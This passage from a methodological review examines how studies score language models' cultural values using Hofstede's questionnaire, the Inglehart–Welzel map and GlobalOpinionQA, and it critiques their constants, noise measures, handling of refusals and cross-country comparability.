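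The scores varied a good deal between languages, but they did not correlate significantly with Hofstede's country scores on any dimension. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that this is weak evidence, because the comparison covers only 13 countries. The disagreement between models is stronger evidence, since only three of the 18 correlations between pairs of models were significant. If the scores reflected values expressed in, say, Greek writing, mBERT and XLM should have ranked the countries similarly, because both learned from Wikipedia.

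Cao and colleagues asked ChatGPT about the average person in the United States, China, Germany, Japan and Spain, in English and in each country's main language. They concluded that ChatGPT was strongly aligned with American culture, based on a rank correlation of 0.70 between its six scores for the United States and Hofstede's. With six points, a correlation that high arises fairly often by chance (p = 0.12). It also fell to 0.41 when they reworded the English prompt.

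A more serious problem is that the calculation ranks the dimensions against one another within a country, where the constants do matter because each dimension has its own. Cao and colleagues set all six to zero. Other values could have changed the order of the dimensions and produced any correlation from −1 to 1. The labels for masculinity and uncertainty avoidance also seem to have been swapped, since applying the masculinity formula to the answers in the appendix gives 35, the number printed as the American score for uncertainty avoidance. Swapping them back raises the correlation to about 0.84, which mostly shows how easily a coefficient calculated from six points can change.

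ChatGPT's answers also changed with what the researchers told it. Its rating of how much an average Chinese person values interesting work ranged from 1 to 3.5. One of the researchers' remarks was just that a Chinese friend didn't care about interesting work. A 2.5-point difference in that rating changes the individualism index by 87.5 points.

Masoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) handled the constants better in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* by comparing regions only within a dimension, where $C$ cancels out. They tested whether a model put the United States, China and the Arab countries in the right order. When the models played a person from each region, GPT-4 averaged 0.11 on a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (correct order), GPT-3.5 averaged −0.39 and Llama 2 −0.73. GPT-4 misplaced the United States on every dimension but China on only a third of them, so Masoud and colleagues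 judged it better at representing China.

Three regions can be ranked in only six orders, so guessing often does well. The result also depends on which places are included. *How Culturally Aligned are Large Language Models?* (Masoud, 2024) summarises the first version of the study, which ranked the United States and China alongside Saudi Arabia and Slovakia and found the fewest errors for the United States.

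### Twenty countries and ten models

Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, tested five American models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and five Chinese ones, including DeepSeek-V2.5 and GLM-4. Each model played an average person from each of 20 countries in each of 20 languages, three times, at the lowest randomness setting. The countries' scores were close together, near the middle of the scale on almost every dimension.

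This made countries with middling human scores, such as India, look well aligned by accident. Sukiennik and colleagues therefore introduced a "deviation ratio":

$$\frac{\text{average distance of the country's human scores from the global average}}{\text{average distance of the model's scores from the country's human scores}}$$

The United States came first with 1.99 and Bangladesh last with 0.59. Among the models, GLM-4 did best, although it was the second smallest.

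If both distances are averages over the six dimensions, a model that ignored the country and always returned the global human average would score exactly 1. Only the United States, Germany, Japan, India and Spain scored above 1, and all except the United States did so barely. For the other 15 countries, the models did worse than they would have by always giving the global average. The ratio also tends to be higher for unusual countries, because its numerator is the country's distance from the global average, which doesn't depend on the model. With the same model error of 20 points, a country 10 points from the global average scores 0.5 and one 25 points away scores 1.25.

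Sukiennik and colleagues found that countries with more web content in their language had higher ratios, and suggested that training data explains the American lead. This explanation may be right, but the United States is so far ahead of the other countries on both measures that it largely determines the correlation.

The Chinese models, too, matched the United States better than China. Luther and Brown reported the same for DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, which they tested alongside four OpenAI models. They added up each model's distance from the American or Chinese scores across the six dimensions, and called a total of 90 or less a strong alignment. They chose the value of $C$ that centred the models' own range on 50, so each model's score depends on which others are in the study. GPT-4.1, asked in Chinese, was 89.25 points from China, just inside the limit. If the study had left out one of its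 36 combinations of model, language and role (GPT-5 playing a Chinese person in English), the same rule for $C$ would have put GPT-4.1 only 61.25 points from China, without any change in its answers. GPT-4o's distance from the United States would have risen from 86.5 to 93, too far to count as a strong alignment.

*CulturePark* (2024), which also measures distance from Hofstede's figures, notes that the constant $C$ can instead be chosen to anchor new data to those figures. Choosing it that way would move a model's scores closer to the target before anyone measured the distance.

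### A questionnaire for comparing countries

The main problem is that the VSM was never meant to score a single respondent, and better constants would not solve it. The official page on its use, Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module*, restricts it to comparing samples from two or more societies, matched on everything except culture. People can compute their personal scores, but according to the page these "do not reveal your culture". In *VSM 2013 now also in Slovenian* (2018), Hofstede's son Gert Jan asked readers to "please, please spread the message" that it is not an individual-level questionnaire.

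This is because answers that correlate across countries may not correlate among people within a country. Suppose that in countries where employees often fear to contradict the boss, people on average also care less about being consulted. Both answers then raise the national index. But within one of those countries, the employees with the most frightening bosses may be the ones who most want to be consulted. For them, one answer raises the index and the other lowers it, so the sum has no clear meaning.

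The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a relationship found between groups also holds between individuals. Taras and Steel (2009), in *Beyond Hofstede*, think researchers fear it too much. They see it as one of several threats to validity and think analyses of groups and of individuals usually give similar results. If so, the sensible course for language models would be to give the questionnaire to many models and check whether the four answers behind an index correlate. The studies above used the formulas without checking this.

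Luther and Brown asked every question 20 times, with randomness set high, and treated the 20 sets of answers as a population. Yet DeepSeek-V3's uncertainty avoidance score was exactly 57.5 in both languages and in all three roles (American, Chinese and unspecified), most likely because it gave nearly the same answers each time. Asking one respondent 20 times gives a better estimate of that respondent's answers, but it doesn't show how 20 people from a country would differ.

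Researchers also cannot match a model to a human sample. Masoud and colleagues entered "nongender" for gender and "Not Applicable" for age. Some of the other questions make little sense for a model. The uncertainty avoidance score, for instance, depends partly on the respondent's health, and a model has none. Luther and Brown asked about the average person's health instead, but then even the model's default answers are its descriptions of other people.

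A model that plays "an average person from Japan" is estimating a national average, so applying a national formula to its answers is not in itself an ecological fallacy. Its score then measures imitation, or knowledge of Japan. Comparing the model's 24 answers with 24 Japanese averages would test that more directly than comparing six indices with adjustable constants. Arora and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because they had no access to the human answers to individual questions.

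### The questionnaire among humans

Hofstede's scores have had critics for decades. The management scholar Brendan McSweeney argued in 2002 that employees of one company can't represent a nation. Michael Minkov wrote in *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture* (2017) that the model "rests partly on faith" and that nobody had ever fully replicated it. Minkov is unlikely to be biased against Hofstede, since the two wrote the VSM manual together.

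Gerlach and Eriksson put the 2013 questions for individualism, power distance and indulgence to 22,863 people in 57 countries, most of them students. They first checked whether answers to the four questions in each index were correlated across countries, using the usual statistic, Cronbach's alpha. It approaches 1 when the answers rise and fall together, and researchers generally want at least 0.7. Alpha was 0.04 for individualism, 0.31 for indulgence and −0.71 for power distance. The negative value means that answers to the power distance questions tended to move in opposite directions. Results were also poor for female students aged 18 to 28, a more closely matched group.

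The new country scores then correlated only 0.23, 0.17 and 0.28 with the published scores for individualism, power distance and indulgence. The student samples did reflect some national differences, since their scores on another set of values, concerning personal autonomy, correlated 0.65 with the World Values Survey. Students may still be untypical, especially on questions about bosses, but Gerlach and Eriksson blame the questionnaire. Hofstede's published scores for power distance and individualism come mainly from the IBM survey, and only one of the four current power distance questions resembles a question from that survey.

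This undermines the studies of models more than any of their own flaws. They score a model's answers to the 2013 questions by closeness to country scores that came largely from other questions. If thousands of real people don't reproduce their own country's scores on this questionnaire, a model that imitated them perfectly wouldn't either, and would be scored as misaligned. None of the studies included a new human sample to measure how close real Chinese or American respondents would come to their country's scores.

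The published scores can change as well. The consultancy The Culture Factor sharply lowered the American individualism score because a study of 56 countries by Minkov and others had revised the index, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Sukiennik and colleagues took their human scores from Hofstede's website when available and otherwise from The Culture Factor, so their 20 countries may not all be on the same individualism scale.

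### Do the questions need a common cause?

Hofstede answered earlier findings of low alpha by saying that the scales had to be reliable because his country scores were well established. Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024) offer a better defence in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, based on what kind of construct a national dimension is.

Anxiety is usually treated as a reflective construct, meaning that it exists before anyone measures it and causes its indicators, such as sweaty palms and worried answers. Those indicators should therefore correlate, and dropping one does little harm. A formative construct is instead made up of its indicators. Socioeconomic status, for example, combines income, education and occupation. Losing a job lowers a person's status without lowering their education, and leaving education out would change what "status" means. Because the indicators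 of a formative construct need not correlate, a low alpha is not necessarily a fault.

Minkov and colleagues hold that national dimensions are group-level constructs that researchers create. They call these dimensions "ecological manifolds", bundles of related variables that together explain differences between nations and need no single underlying factor. On this view, psychologists are wrong to demand that a national index pass tests designed for the traits of individual minds. Borsboom, who held that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute causes differences in the scores, would presumably reply that such an index summarises countries without measuring anything in them.

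The defence works better for Hofstede's general approach than for the 2013 questionnaire. Even the variables in a bundle must be associated, and Gerlach and Eriksson, who calculated alpha from country averages, found hardly any association among the individualism items and a negative one among the power distance items. An index without an underlying cause must also be judged by what it explains, and a weak correlation with earlier scores for the same dimension counts against it.

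The defence makes a model's default answers harder to interpret. If power distance were a trait that causes people's answers, researchers could ask whether something similar causes a model's, but if it is a summary of how nations differ, it has no meaning for a respondent that isn't a nation. Researchers could build similar dimensions for models by finding which answers vary together across many models and what those patterns explain. There is no reason to expect the results to match Hofstede's six dimensions or his weights of 25, 35 and 40. A "power distance" index for models would also have to predict something about them, such as how often they advise an employee not to contradict the boss.

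## Placing models on the Inglehart–Welzel map of world cultures

Hofstede's scores came mainly from the employees of one company, but a rival summary, the Inglehart–Welzel map, uses national samples. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel placed countries on a chart with two axes, using answers to ten questions from the World Values Survey and a sister survey, the European Values Study. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), one axis runs from traditional to secular values and reflects how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and reflects how free people are from obligations to their kin when they plan their lives.

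*Inglehart's values*, a list of the survey questions, assigns these five to the traditional–secular axis. The other five belong to the survival–self-expression axis.

| Traditional to secular | Survival to self-expression |
|---|---|
| Importance of God in your life | Happiness |
| Justifiability of abortion | Whether most people can be trusted |
| Pride in your nationality | Justifiability of homosexuality |
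| Whether more respect for authority would be good | Whether you have signed, or might sign, a petition |
| Qualities children should learn, such as obedience or independence | Goals for the country, such as order or free speech |

### From ten answers to one point

The best-known study of language models on this map is *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), which *PNAS Nexus* published in expanded form in 2024. Tao and colleagues first rebuilt the map from 393,536 interviews conducted in 112 countries between 2005 and 2022.

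The ten questions have different scales, so the first step is to standardise the answers. If $r_i$ is a person's answer to question $i$, and $\bar{r}_i$ and $s_i$ are the average and standard deviation of everyone's answers, the standardised answer is

$$z_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}_i}{s_i}$$

The next step is principal component analysis, a method for summarising many correlated variables in a few. A component is a weighted sum of the standardised answers:

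$$\text{PC}_1 = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_{10} z_{10}$$

The weights of the first component are the ones that spread people out as much as possible, for a fixed overall size of the weights. Questions whose answers tend to go together therefore get large weights. The second component does the same with the variation that remains. A varimax rotation then turns the two axes so that each question counts heavily on one and little on the other, which makes the axes easier to name. Finally, two fixed formulas stretch and shift the scores to fit the published map:

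$$x = 1.81\,\text{PC}_1 + 0.38, \qquad y = 1.61\,\text{PC}_2 - 0.01$$

A country's position is the average of its respondents' scores. Tao and colleagues scored a model as if it were one more respondent. They standardised its ten answers using the averages and standard deviations of the human answers, then applied the weights derived from those human answers.

In this dataset, two components explain 39 percent of the variation between people in their ten answers, so two respondents can land on the same point with quite different answers. The map captures more of the variation between countries. According to *Exploring the Unknown* (2011), Inglehart found that two dimensions accounted for over half of the differences between nations on more than twenty variables. The same two dimensions appeared again in the 1995–1998 surveys, which included 23 additional countries.

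Individuals also scatter much more widely than national averages. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026), the countries fit between about −2 and 3 on the self-expression axis, but the chart of individuals runs from −4 to 4. A model that always picks the most tolerant option can therefore land beyond every country on the map, in a region where many individuals fall.

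### Five GPT models among 107 countries

Tao and colleagues tested five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. They dropped five countries (Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan) because at least one of the ten questions had no valid answers there, which left 107. To find each model's default position, they told it that it was "an average human being" answering a survey. They repeated this with nine similar descriptions, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen", and averaged the results. The exception was GPT-3, which OpenAI withdrew before they could try more than one description. They measured alignment as the straight-line distance between the model's point and a country's.

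By default, GPT-4o was closest to Finland (at a distance of 0.20) and Andorra (0.21), GPT-4 Turbo to the Netherlands (0.21), GPT-3.5 Turbo to Sweden (0.24) and GPT-4 to Australia (0.86). Jordan was farthest from all four, at distances of 4.10 to 5.14. All five models tested were on the self-expression side of the map. They differed more on the axis from traditional to secular-rational values, with no clear trend from older to newer models.

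Tao and colleagues then tried cultural prompting, telling each model that it was born and lived in a given country. They then remeasured the model's distance from that country on the map.

| Model | Average distance by default | With cultural prompting | Countries where prompting helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
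| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The share of countries for which prompting helped is a poor guide to how much it helped. Prompting improved results for more countries with GPT-3 than with GPT-4o, but the average improvement was a third as large. Changes for individual countries were also large in both directions. When GPT-4o was told to answer as a person from a given country instead of as an average human, its distance to Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance to Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. The distances to Switzerland, Luxembourg and Andorra rose by similar amounts.

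That result makes it hard to interpret the model's default position as evidence that it holds Finnish values. The model shows a close resemblance to Finland by default, but its imitation of Finland is poor when it is asked to answer as a Finn. This may be because it answers in whole numbers and exaggerates. A caricature of a tolerant Finn rates homosexuality 10, but the Finnish average is lower because it includes people who disagree. Abels and colleagues found a different error in Gemma 4 31B, a newer Google model, whose answers moved towards the named country but not far enough.

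The baseline for judging cultural prompting is also rather easy to beat. The default position is near one edge of the map, far from most countries, so any move towards the middle shortens the average distance. A fixed point at the centre of the map would be a stricter baseline. On Sukiennik and colleagues' Hofstede scores, a similar constant answer beat the models for most countries.

Later work on other models has found the same general pattern. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, a 2026 follow-up, studied open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It used software that automatically rewrites prompts to bring a model's answers closer to a country's. The average distance fell, but some countries remained poorly matched. When Abels and colleagues asked Gemma 4 31B to answer as a typical human, its answers placed it among the Catholic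 countries of Europe.

Tao and colleagues suggested three possible causes for the lean towards self-expression: the English prompts, training text that overrepresents some parts of the world, and the values of an American development team. Their study can't separate these causes, because every prompt was in English and every model came from one company. They also speculated that human feedback during training had made GPT-3.5 Turbo more secular than GPT-3.

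### Twelve models and thirty prompts

Nguyen and Ahmad attribute only the training-data explanation to Tao and colleagues. They set out to test it on a wider range of models and to find out how stable a model's position is. Of their twelve models, three run only on their developers' servers (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and nine are small open-weight models from American, French, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. They calibrated the map on the 88 countries with complete data for all ten questions.

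Each model answered every question under 30 prompts, which combined the ten descriptions of the respondent used by Tao and colleagues with three tones. The standard tone just asked for an answer, the friendly tone added phrases such as "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", and the combative tone demanded a direct and decisive reply. In a separate test, the researchers repeated one prompt ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random part of a model's word choice.

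They then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio (NSR) for every pair of a model and a question:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_\text{seed} + \sigma_\text{prompt}}{\sigma_\text{culture}}$$

Here $\sigma_\text{seed}$ is the standard deviation of the model's answers over the ten repeats, and $\sigma_\text{prompt}$ is the standard deviation over the 30 prompts. The "signal", $\sigma_\text{culture}$, is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question. A ratio above 1 means the noise in one model's answers exceeds the typical difference between models.

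Take Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and the question about homosexuality. Its ratings had a standard deviation of 1.40 over the repeats and 1.51 over the prompts, and the models' averages had a standard deviation of 2.16. The ratio is

$$\frac{1.40 + 1.51}{2.16} = 1.35$$

so this pair fails. Refusals left three of the 120 pairs without a ratio. Of the other 117, 49 had a ratio above 1, or 42 percent, and 14 had a ratio above 2. The questions about abortion and national goals had the highest median ratios, and the one about children's qualities had the lowest.

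| Model | Self-expression (x) | Secular (y) | Questions with NSR above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
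| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi 6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no position | no position | 4 of 8 |
| AceGPT 7B | no position | no position | 4 of 9 |

The positions in the table are for the standard tone. Changing the tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units and Qwen2.5 3B by at most 0.11. On average, both the friendly and the combative tone shifted models towards the self-expressive, secular corner. Averaging over more prompts in the same tone would not remove this shift, because it is systematic.

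Nguyen and Ahmad describe 2.4 units as comparable to the distances between countries. That is true of their map, but its units may differ from those of Tao and colleagues' map because Nguyen and Ahmad calculated the components from national averages rather than from individual answers. National averages vary less than individual answers, so a one-step change in a model's answer probably moves the model farther on Nguyen and Ahmad's map.

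Despite the noise, all ten models with a position on the map were in the self-expressive half. This is the most robust finding of both studies. Differences in tone or wording don't explain it, and it holds for the Chinese models, whose training data included a lot of Chinese text. Nguyen and Ahmad take the Chinese results as a reason to doubt the training-data explanation. But those models presumably learned from plenty of English text too, and they answered in English, so their results don't rule it out.

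It is less clear that the finding is about Western values. Each question on the self-expression axis has an answer that suits a polite assistant: happy, trusting, tolerant, willing to sign a petition and in favour of free speech. A model trained to be pleasant might give all five answers without sharing anything more specific with Finland or Australia. Researchers could check this by calculating where a respondent who always gave the pleasant answer would fall on the map. If that point were near the models, their position would be weak evidence of Western values in particular. The models also differ by more than five units on the other axis, which would be unexpected if they shared a single Western outlook.

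### A ratio that depends on the other models

The NSR has a useful purpose, but its denominator, $\sigma_\text{culture}$, measures how much the twelve models differ, despite its name, and would change with a different set of models. On homosexuality, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a ratio of 1.23 / 2.16 = 0.57, well below the limit, even though most of the alternative prompts changed its rating. If the other models had been more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same answers from Claude would have given a ratio of 2.46.

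For a claim about countries, the relevant signal is the difference between countries. On abortion, the Chilean and Australian averages are 2.69 points apart, while Nguyen and Ahmad count 1.46 as signal. A model could fail their test and still answer consistently enough to show which of the two averages it is closer to. Another might pass because the other models differ widely, even though its own answers are too inconsistent to show whether it is closer to Chile or Peru.

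Adding the two standard deviations is also a severe choice, as Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge. If the two kinds of error are independent, they partly cancel, and the usual way to combine them is the square root of the sum of their squares. For Phi-3 Mini on homosexuality, that gives 2.06 instead of 2.91, and a ratio of 0.95, so the pair passes. With this formula, about 37 of the 117 pairs in their full table, still nearly a third, would have a ratio above 1, rather than 49.

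The ratio describes the noise in a single answer, while positions on the map are steadier because they average over ten prompts. If the 30 prompts were a random sample of reasonable wordings, the standard error of Phi-3 Mini's average rating would be about $1.51/\sqrt{30} = 0.28$ points. But they aren't a random sample, and the shared effect of tone shows why that matters.

The comparison between models isn't quite fair either, because Anthropic offers no way to set a random seed. Nguyen and Ahmad therefore ran Claude without random sampling, so its $\sigma_\text{seed}$ is zero by construction and its true ratios could be higher.

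Nguyen and Ahmad state that the NSR checks reliability, not validity, and their own table illustrates the difference. Qwen2.5 3B is the steadiest model, with no ratio above 1 and almost no response to tone, yet it is so far up the secular axis that they had to mark it at the edge of their chart. GPT-4o mini is nearly as steady, but it is about three units from GPT-4o, a model from the same company and family. National culture is unlikely to explain that gap.

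They recommend excluding questions with a ratio above 1 before drawing cultural conclusions. This would remove a median of four of the ten questions per model, and the questions removed would differ between models. The advice is sensible for studies that report each question separately, but it rules out using the map, which needs answers to all ten questions to produce comparable positions.

### Refusals as missing data

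Llama 3.1 8B did not rate homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 prompts. AceGPT 7B, trained for Arabic speakers, did not give a number for national pride under any of them, and it skipped several other questions when the prompts used certain tones. A model needs answers to all ten questions to be placed on the map, so neither model has a position.

Every simple way of handling refusals and missing answers has a drawback. Recording refusals as zero variation would make the models that refuse most often look the most reliable. Filling in the midpoint of the scale assigns the model an opinion it didn't give. Nguyen and Ahmad did this for AceGPT's missing answer, as an illustration, and this placed the model at about (0.5, 1.5), closest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe. Leaving the model out avoids making up an answer, but then the map shows only models that give opinions,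 and these may differ from the rest in the respects the map is meant to measure.

Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also distort the results. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT had refused to answer the original wording. The median NSR for that question was 1.45, and it fell to 0.95 when they restored the survey's wording. Later tests examined a separate problem, the effects of answer format, more systematically.

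Nguyen and Ahmad suspect that safety training causes the refusals, because the refused questions concern sensitive topics. This is plausible for Llama. AceGPT's refusal may have a simpler explanation. The prompt asks how proud the respondent is of "your nationality" but describes the respondent only as "an average human being", with no country, so declining may be the most sensible answer. Some refusals were also inconsistent under random sampling, where AceGPT rated its national pride in five of ten repeats and Llama rated homosexuality in three. The highest ratio in the study, 5.56 for AceGPT on abortion, is based on only 14 usable answers out of 40.

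Tao and colleagues had far fewer refusals, all from GPT-3.5 Turbo during cultural prompting. Their counts contain an error. They report two refusals to rate homosexuality, but also say they dropped Libya because the model refused that question in all ten wordings. Missing answers also affect the human data. All five countries they left out for lack of data have Muslim majorities, and Muslim-majority countries were among the farthest from the models.

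### Are the countries comparable with one another?

Even if a model's position were perfectly steady, its distance to Jordan or Finland would mean little unless the Jordanian and Finnish points were comparable, which requires measurement invariance. *Correction for measurement error in invariance testing* explains that surveys assume two people with the same opinion will choose the same answer. This assumption fails if they understand the question or the answer options differently.

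Researchers usually test for invariance at three levels. Configural invariance requires the same questions to group together in every country. Metric invariance also requires each question to be related to the underlying value equally strongly in every country. Scalar invariance further requires people with the same level of the underlying value to give the same answers on average, whatever their country. Researchers can safely compare national averages only if scalar invariance holds.

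In 2016 the political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested both axes of the map and two newer indices by Welzel on World Values Survey data from 1981 to 2014. They concluded that the values were mostly not comparable across countries, except among a few rich Western ones. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, points out that their test of Welzel's newer indices covered only four of ten cultural zones, and three of those zones were represented by one country each.

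Sokolov ran a fuller test on one of those indices, emancipative values, which developed out of the self-expression axis. It combines twelve questions on personal autonomy, sexual and reproductive choice, gender equality and people's say in public life. The index failed even configural invariance. In every zone, at least one question had a weak, insignificant or negative link to the value it was meant to measure. Only the "choice" questions, on homosexuality, abortion and divorce, passed the stronger tests, using a method that tolerates small differences between countries.

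Averaging over a large sample does not solve the problem. Sokolov writes the answer of person $i$ in country $g$ to question $j$ as

$$y_{ijg} = \eta_{ijg} + u_{jg} + \varepsilon_{ijg}$$

where $\eta$ is the person's real view, $\varepsilon$ is individual error and $u$ is an error that everyone in the country shares, for instance because of a bad translation. Individual errors cancel out in an average, but $u$ remains. Imagine two countries where nearly everyone is equally in favour of something, on a scale from 1 to 4. If people in one country like extreme answers and people in the other avoid them, the averages could be close to 4 and 3. The gap is a third of the whole scale, with no difference in opinion.

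Welzel and Inglehart replied to such criticism in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), arguing that their indices describe societies, so the questions need not correlate among individuals. Like Minkov, they treat the index as formative, meaning that its questions define the construct. For them, the proper test is whether national scores relate to other variables. According to Sokolov, they reported that their indices explained 60 to 80 percent of the variation in economic development, cultural legacy and institutional performance across about 100 countries. In a sharper reply, which Rudnev published in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), Welzel dismissed the charge that formative constructs are authoritarian, writing that by that logic medicine could no longer define health.

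Sokolov's best objection draws on Inglehart and Welzel's own theory, which holds that prosperity changes what individuals value and that those individuals then press for democracy. If so, individual values have to be measurable in the same way everywhere. Sokolov also argues that shared national errors can inflate the correlations that Welzel and Inglehart rely on. In the one case where he could correct for this, the correlation between "choice" and willingness to fight for one's country shrank only slightly, from −0.50 to −0.44.

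As a second defence, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance?* that questions correlate weakly in some countries simply because nearly everyone there chooses the same end of the scale. If half of a sample says yes to each of two questions, the answers can correlate perfectly. If half says yes to one question but only 5 percent to the other, the correlation can't exceed 0.23, even if everyone in that 5 percent says yes to both. A test would then detect a difference between countries even though everyone understood the questions in the same way.

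This flaw in the tests makes a failed test weaker evidence of misunderstanding, but it doesn't show that the answers are comparable. Sokolov had also used a method designed for ordered answer categories, which should reduce the problem. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, objected that correlating national scores with outside variables presupposes that the scores are comparable. Poortinga and co-authors, in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, agreed that researchers can misuse invariance tests, but used simulations and the "choice" data to argue that a biased measure can still produce the expected correlations. Welzel's side defended its position in *Against the Mainstream* (2023). Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a pragmatic approach*, takes a middle position, arguing that passing an invariance test doesn't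 guarantee that a measure is equivalent across groups and that data that fail can still be useful.

Even if Welzel is entirely right about countries, his argument does not extend to language models. His evidence is that national scores are associated with national outcomes such as democracy, and a model has no such outcomes. A model's position on the map would have to predict something about its own behaviour, as would a power distance index for models. Tao and colleagues themselves warn against assuming that survey answers predict a model's behaviour.

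Keeping only the questions that work best with human respondents may not make the map more reliable for models. Sokolov's results favour the "choice" questions, two of which, on homosexuality and abortion, are on the map. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer either, and abortion had the highest median noise of the ten questions in Nguyen and Ahmad's study. The question about children's qualities, which models answer most consistently, overlaps with the autonomy part of Welzel's index, which failed the invariance test.

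## GlobalOpinionQA and the comparison of answer distributions

A country's position on the Inglehart–Welzel map is an average, which can hide the most common answer, as the Chilean average on abortion did. Some survey questions have no average because their options have no order. One asks whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable, not a moral issue, or dependent on the situation. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, avoids both problems by using whole distributions of answers. For each question, it compares the share of people who chose each option with the probability a model gave that option.

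GlobalOpinionQA has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, with answers from each country surveyed. 2,203 of the questions come from the Global Attitudes surveys of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 353 come from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. Most are about politics or particular countries and regions, so a score on the full set reflects views on public affairs more than views on family life or manners. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses a processed version with 2,088 questions and 131 countries, and Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell drew on the dataset for their stability tests.

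### The formula and a divided country

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives to option $i$, $c_i$ the share of the country that chose it, and $m_i$ the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon distance between the distributions is

$$D = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i c_i \log_2 \frac{c_i}{m_i}}$$

With base-2 logarithms, $D$ is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. The similarity on one question is $1 - D$, and a model's score for a country is the average similarity over all the questions.

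Suppose a question has answers from 1 to 5, and half of a country chooses 1 while the other half chooses 5. The table scores four imaginary models against that country. The last column gives the Earth Mover's Distance, which *Demographic Pluralism* reports alongside Jensen–Shannon distance. Earth Mover's Distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. In this table, 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

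| Model | Gap between averages | Similarity ($1 - D$) | Earth Mover's Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Answers at random | 0 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Always answers 1 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Answers 1 half the time and 5 half the time | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model that always answers 3 and the random model both have the same average answer as the country, although nobody there answered 3. Comparing distributions shows that neither model matches the country's spread of answers. For the random model, the averages $m_i$ are 0.35, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.35, the two sums are 0.277 and 0.515, and $D$ is 0.63.

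The Jensen–Shannon distance also has a weakness, because it ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country answered 1, a model that always answered 2 would get a similarity score of 0, and so would a model that always answered 5. The Earth Mover's Distance would be 0.25 for the first model and 1 for the second. The Jensen–Shannon distance is the more sensible choice for questions whose options have no order, such as the one about unmarried sex.

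Scores also depend on which questions a researcher keeps and how the model has to answer. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, a 2026 paper that uses the same kind of distance, warns that its GlobalOpinionQA figures can't be compared with those from other evaluations.

### Three ways of asking

Durmus and colleagues tested one Anthropic model, trained mostly on English text and on feedback from North Americans. They asked each question in three conditions.

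In the default condition, the model got the question as the survey worded it. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

Cross-national prompting, GlobalOpinionQA's version of cultural prompting, asks a model how someone from a named country would answer. In tests with six countries, the model's answers generally became most similar to those of the country named. But an improvement over hundreds of questions can hide caricature in individual ones. About 31 percent of both Russians and Americans called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8 percent by default and 73.9 percent when asked about Russia. With the Russia prompt, it gave "morally acceptable" 0.5 percent, although 42.1 percent of Russians had chosen it.

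The wording of that prompt may partly explain the result. "How would someone from Russia answer?" is a question about one person, so a confident guess is a reasonable reply, but the researchers scored the guess against a whole population's answers.

In the linguistic condition, the questions were in Russian, Chinese or Turkish and named no country. The model translated them itself, and native speakers rated a sample of its translations between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5. Its answers were still closest to those of the same mostly Western countries. One question asked whether the government should be able to stop people from calling for violent protests. When asked in English how a Turk would answer, the model answered yes, as 57 percent of Turks did, but when asked the question in Turkish, it gave an answer defending free speech.

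Durmus and colleagues warned in a footnote that the construct validity of these surveys is limited when the respondent is a model.

### What a model's spread stands for

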